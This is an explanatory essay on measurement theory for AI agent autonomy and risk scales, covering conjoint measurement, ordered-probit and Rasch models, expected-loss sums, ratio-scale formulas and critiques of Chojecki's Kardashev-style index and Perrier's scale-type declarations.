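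Suppose security assessors classify agents by three levels of autonomy and three levels of access to a company's systems. They then rank the nine combinations by risk, from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest).

| | Low access | Medium access | High access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomy level 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Autonomy level 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The first rule, independence, requires the autonomy levels to have the same order at every level of access, and the access levels to have the same order at every level of autonomy. This table meets the rule because the ranks rise along every row and down every column. Independence would fail if more autonomy raised the risk from most agents but lowered it for an agent that shuts down overheating machinery, because waiting for approval would delay the shutdown.

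The second rule is double cancellation. Call the values of the autonomy levels a₁, a₂ and a₃, and those of the access levels x₁, x₂ and x₃. If risk follows their sum, the table requires

a₂ + x₁ > a₁ + x₂, because rank 3 is above rank 2, and

a₃ + x₂ > a₂ + x₃, because rank 8 is above rank 7.

Adding the two inequalities puts a₂ and x₂ on both sides. Cancelling them leaves

a₃ + x₁ > a₁ + x₃.

An agent with autonomy level 3 and low access should therefore be riskier than one with autonomy level 1 and high access, but the assessors ranked them the other way, 4 against 5. No values assigned to the levels of autonomy and access can produce sums that follow this table, so a points total cannot reproduce the assessors' judgement, even if the levels are recoded or weighted.

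If the assessors had swapped ranks 4 and 5, the table would have passed. Adding autonomy values of 0, 5 and 8 to access values of 0, 4 and 6 would then reproduce all nine ranks, as would other sets of values. The revised ranks show that the first step on the autonomy ladder is larger than the second, but the second could be anywhere from almost zero to almost as large as the first.

A finer second attribute can determine the steps more exactly. Suppose access is a spending limit that the assessors can set to any amount, and they start at L₀.

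1. Find the limit L₁ at which an agent at autonomy level 1 is exactly as risky as one at level 2 with limit L₀.
2. Find L₂ in the same way, so that level 1 with L₂ matches level 2 with L₁, and continue to L₃ and beyond.
3. Use these limits as a ruler. Neighbouring limits differ in risk by exactly one step from level 1 to level 2. If level 3 with L₀ matches level 2 with L₃, the step from 2 to 3 is three times as large as the step from 1 to 2.

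This method assumes that a suitable limit always exists and that people can tell when two risks are equal. The cancellation rules must also hold, and satisfying them on a small table is weak evidence that they do. Of the 42 ways to rank the nine combinations in a three-by-three table without ties so that ranks rise along every row and column, 36 satisfy double cancellation. Two scales of five levels allow 100 separate tests of double cancellation instead of one, and passing all of them would be much stronger evidence.

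Conversely, noise can produce a false violation. The table above fails only because of the order of two neighbouring ranks, which an assessor might easily reverse on another day. This sensitivity is one reason why psychologists have made little practical use of the theory. Several assessors should rank the combinations independently, and a violation is credible if most of their rankings show it. In that case, the organisation can base its decisions on the table itself, as CERT/CC does, without needing a sum.

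Even a perfect result concerns only trade-offs within one system and does not by itself justify adding values across systems. Suppose autonomy levels 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 5 and 8. A fleet with one agent at level 1 and one at level 3 then has a mean of 4, and a fleet with two agents at level 2 has a mean of 5. But the assessors could equally replace every value v with 2^v and multiply the values for autonomy and access instead of adding them. The products rank the nine combinations exactly as the sums do, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either set of values. The autonomy values are now 1, 32 and 256, and the means are 128.5 and 32, so the first fleet has the higher mean.

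### Estimating the steps with a model

A statistical model can produce spacing between levels from data that contain only levels or successes and failures. The ordered-probit model, for example, fits a bell curve to the shares at each level. In year two of the company's survey, 20, 30, 25, 15 and 10 percent of systems were at levels 1 to 5. The model therefore places the boundaries between levels at the points with 20, 50, 75 and 90 percent of the curve below them, and the distances between boundaries give the widths of levels 2, 3 and 4.

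An exponential distribution, in which most systems have low values and a few have very high ones, fits the same shares. The table gives each width as a multiple of level 2's width.

| Assumed shape | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.47 | 1.95 |

The levels become narrower towards the top under the bell curve and wider under the exponential. Both shapes reproduce the five shares exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The spacing in the first row therefore comes from assuming a bell curve, not from measuring the levels.

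The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, makes a more demanding assumption and offers more in return. It applies when several systems attempt the same tasks, and it sets

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

In this model, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, for every system and every task. This puts ability on an interval scale. Data can show that the model is wrong, for example if an additional unit raises the odds more on some tasks than on others.

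An organisation could extend the assisted evaluation of Feng and colleagues, in which a user gives an agent more and more help until it succeeds, by having several agents attempt the same tasks at every level of help. The change in the log odds of success between two levels would measure the effect of the added help. If removing approvals lowered every agent's log odds by 0.5 and removing advice lowered them by 1.5, the second step would be three times as large as the first.

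But the units would still come from the curve that turns ability into a chance of success. Under the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. Under a straight line, the first improvement is about one and a half times the second. Lewis cites a test of both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The two fit the data almost equally well: the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in results and the straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, for 86.8%.

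Relaxing the assumption so that each task may have a curve of any rising shape, as in Mokken scaling, lets the model fit far more data, but it yields only an order, which still can't be added. Lewis sees a choice between "the right ruler for the wrong thing" and a scale for the right thing without equal units. The Rasch unit measures the wrong thing because it measures success at the chosen tasks, and autonomy could rise with that success along a curve of almost any shape.

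Lewis also recounts a deeper worry raised by the psychologist Joel Michell. Suppose the tasks discriminated perfectly, so that every system above a task's threshold always passed and every system below it always failed. The results would show which thresholds a system had cleared, but not how far apart those thresholds were. It seems odd that better measurement should eliminate the interval scale. Lewis answers that all-or-nothing tasks may be less informative, because a probability of success carries more information than a pass or a fail. This answer is persuasive only if the variation in a system's results reflects its ability rather than noise in the test.

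Time horizons are measured in minutes, but they also depend on a statistical model. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed lowered its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter time. Because the horizon fell when the system did better, there is a fault in the statistical model's assumptions.

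Nguyen and Fithian estimate the difficulty of each task from the systems' results, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They find that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their units of difficulty also depend on the logistic curve, but this finding probably doesn't depend much on that choice. If systems succeed almost as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, any smooth curve will give those tasks similar difficulties.

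### Adding expected harms

People often sum autonomy levels because they want to know how much damage a fleet of agents might do. They can estimate this directly by adding up the expected yearly loss from each agent. To find that loss for an agent at a given level, they can multiply the yearly chance of each kind of incident by its cost and add the results.

Suppose the expected annual loss is $2,000 for an agent at level 2, $5,000 at level 3 and $60,000 at level 5. Fleet A, with agents at levels 2, 2 and 5, has an expected annual loss of $64,000. Fleet B, with agents at levels 2, 3 and 3, has an expected annual loss of $12,000. The level numbers are now used only to look up each agent's expected loss, so recoding them does not change the totals.

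These sums are justified because the expected value of a total is always the total of the expected values, even if the incidents are related. The expected total does not measure how the losses are spread out. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of $1 million, the expected total is $1 million a year. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together, the expected total is the same, but there is a 1% chance a year of losing $100 million. A company that could not survive such a loss needs to report that chance separately.

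The expected loss in dollars for each autonomy level is hard to estimate. It also depends on the agents' access and tools, so a figure from one fleet may be badly wrong for another with the same levels. Estimating the loss for each combination of autonomy and access is safer than estimating it for autonomy alone. Serious incidents are also rare, which makes their rate uncertain. If a company has run its level 5 agents for a combined 100 years without a disaster, the yearly rate per agent could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. If a disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss could be from almost nothing to $300,000 per agent per year.

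Before injuries, privacy breaches and broken machines can be added together, someone has to convert them to one unit. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does this in a safety score for robots. By default, a near miss counts as 0.25, a minor incident as 1, a major incident as 5 and a critical incident as 20. The score is 1 minus the weighted number of incidents per 100 hours, with a minimum of 0.

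These weights count one critical incident as 80 near misses, but that ratio never affects the result because a single critical incident sets the score to 0. One minor incident per 100 hours also sets it to 0, so a robot that regularly scrapes a wall can score the same as one that has severely injured someone. Such flaws are easy to find and correct because Chojecki publishes the weights, whereas the relative weights implicit in a sum of autonomy levels are harder to see.

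Money can also measure benefits. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking estimates of economic impact or what people are willing to pay, while acknowledging that these figures arrive late and are hard to obtain. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress for a similar reason. The amount a buyer would pay for an upgrade measures its value to that buyer, but not how much more capable or autonomous the system has become. Likewise, an organisation that adds expected harms should report the result as total expected harm.

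### Ratio scales with separate units

An organisation may want to combine several physical measurements into one score, but a true zero on every scale is not enough to make their sum meaningful. Suppose one agent runs unattended for 30 minutes and may spend $20, and another runs for 10 minutes and may spend $50. Adding minutes to dollars gives 50 and 60, so the second agent scores higher. If time is measured in seconds, the sums are 1,820 and 650, and the first agent scores higher.

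The products behave differently. They are 600 and 500 in minutes and 36,000 and 30,000 in seconds, so the first agent's score is 1.2 times the second's in either unit. Marichal and Mesiar cite a general result of this kind. If each input has its own ratio scale, the output is also on a ratio scale, and the formula is continuous, the only meaningful formulas are

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = a x₁^c₁ x₂^c₂ … xₙ^cₙ, with a > 0.

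A change of unit has to change every score by the same factor. When a score is a product, doubling the number of minutes in it always doubles the score. When the scores are sums, the same doubling multiplies the first agent's score by 1.6 and the second's by about 1.17, so the ratio between them changes.

Ratio scales therefore allow more than one dimension to affect the overall ranking, which separate ordinal scales do not. But they don't determine the exponent for each quantity. If money is squared, the scores become 12,000 and 25,000, and the second agent scores higher whatever units are used. The exponents express how much each quantity matters, and whoever chooses them has to defend the choice. Quantities can still be added when they all share a unit, as hours of unattended work or dollars of expected loss do, because changing the unit then multiplies every term by the same factor.

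### The Kardashev-style scale

Chojecki combines measurements with a formula that has the right form. The scale takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilisations by the energy they can extract. It scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and self-revision, which is the ability to improve without human help. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean,

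C = (∏ x^w)^(1/W),

where x is a system's score on an axis, w is the weight of that axis and W is the sum of the weights. This is a product of powers, as the theorem requires.

The inputs do not meet the theorem's other condition. The autonomy axis starts from a count of uninterrupted actions, which has a true zero, and divides it by a cap. Chojecki then rescales the result, and the raw result r on every other axis, with the formula

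x = (r − L) ÷ (U − L),

and cuts it off at 0 and 1. The lower anchor L is normally the result of a strong baseline system, and the upper anchor U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. The zero on each axis is therefore wherever the baseline happens to be, much as zero Celsius is where water freezes.

Changing that zero can change a ranking. Consider two axes with equal weights, and two systems with these raw results.

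| | Autonomy | Generality | Index with L = 0 on both | Index with L = 0.4 on generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| System Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Y scores slightly higher when both lower anchors are 0 and both upper anchors are 1. If the evaluators choose a stronger baseline for generality, X scores much higher, although neither system has changed. If L is 0 and no score reaches the cut-off, moving only the upper anchor would be harmless because it would multiply every score on that axis by the same factor.

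Chojecki states that the index is unaffected by increasing transformations of an axis that the rescaling absorbs. This is correct but covers very few transformations. The rescaled scores stay the same if the raw results and the anchors are both converted to another unit. The rescaling cannot absorb a curved transformation, such as taking logarithms, or a different baseline. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish the anchors and keep them fixed while a leaderboard runs, which makes scores comparable within that period, but the zero is still set by convention.

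A geometric mean also gives an overall score of 0 to any system that scores 0 on a weighted axis. Chojecki intends this as a penalty for lopsided systems. But the two lowest levels of the scale, for fixed scripts and for agents built on language models, both have a self-revision score of 0 by definition. Every system at either level therefore gets an overall score of 0, which can't distinguish a simple script from an agent that plans its own work.

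The levels avoid most of these problems. Evaluators assign them by checking separate thresholds, such as an autonomy score of at least 0.75 and a planning score of at least 0.7, and by testing whether the system can keep improving. The thresholds still depend on the anchors, but evaluators don't have to decide how much a gain on one axis offsets a loss on another.

### Stating what the numbers record

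Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that AI researchers identify a measurement's type of scale before calculating with it. In Perrier's classification, a leaderboard position is ordinal, a capability score from a model like Rasch's could be interval, and training time and energy use are ratio. Perrier also suggests using conjoint measurement for trade-offs between performance and efficiency, but does not test this.

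The most practical part is a declaration to accompany every claim about a measurement. It lists the things being measured and the relations between them, the numbers and their structure, the rule that assigns the numbers to the things, and the admissible transformations.

The claim that a company's agents worked unattended for 400 hours last month is about periods of work, which can follow one another. A clock assigns each period a positive number, these numbers can be added, and the admissible transformations are changes of unit. The claim that the mean autonomy level is 2.65 is about agents ordered by the role of their users. A reviewer uses written definitions to assign each agent a number from 1 to 5. Any strictly increasing transformation of these numbers is admissible, so the mean has no fixed value.

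The declaration needs supporting evidence, because a company could declare its ladder an interval scale without any. Perrier leaves open how to establish the right type of scale for most attributes of AI, and calls this a major theoretical challenge. An AI system may also change through further training while it is being measured, so even a sound measurement may soon be out of date.
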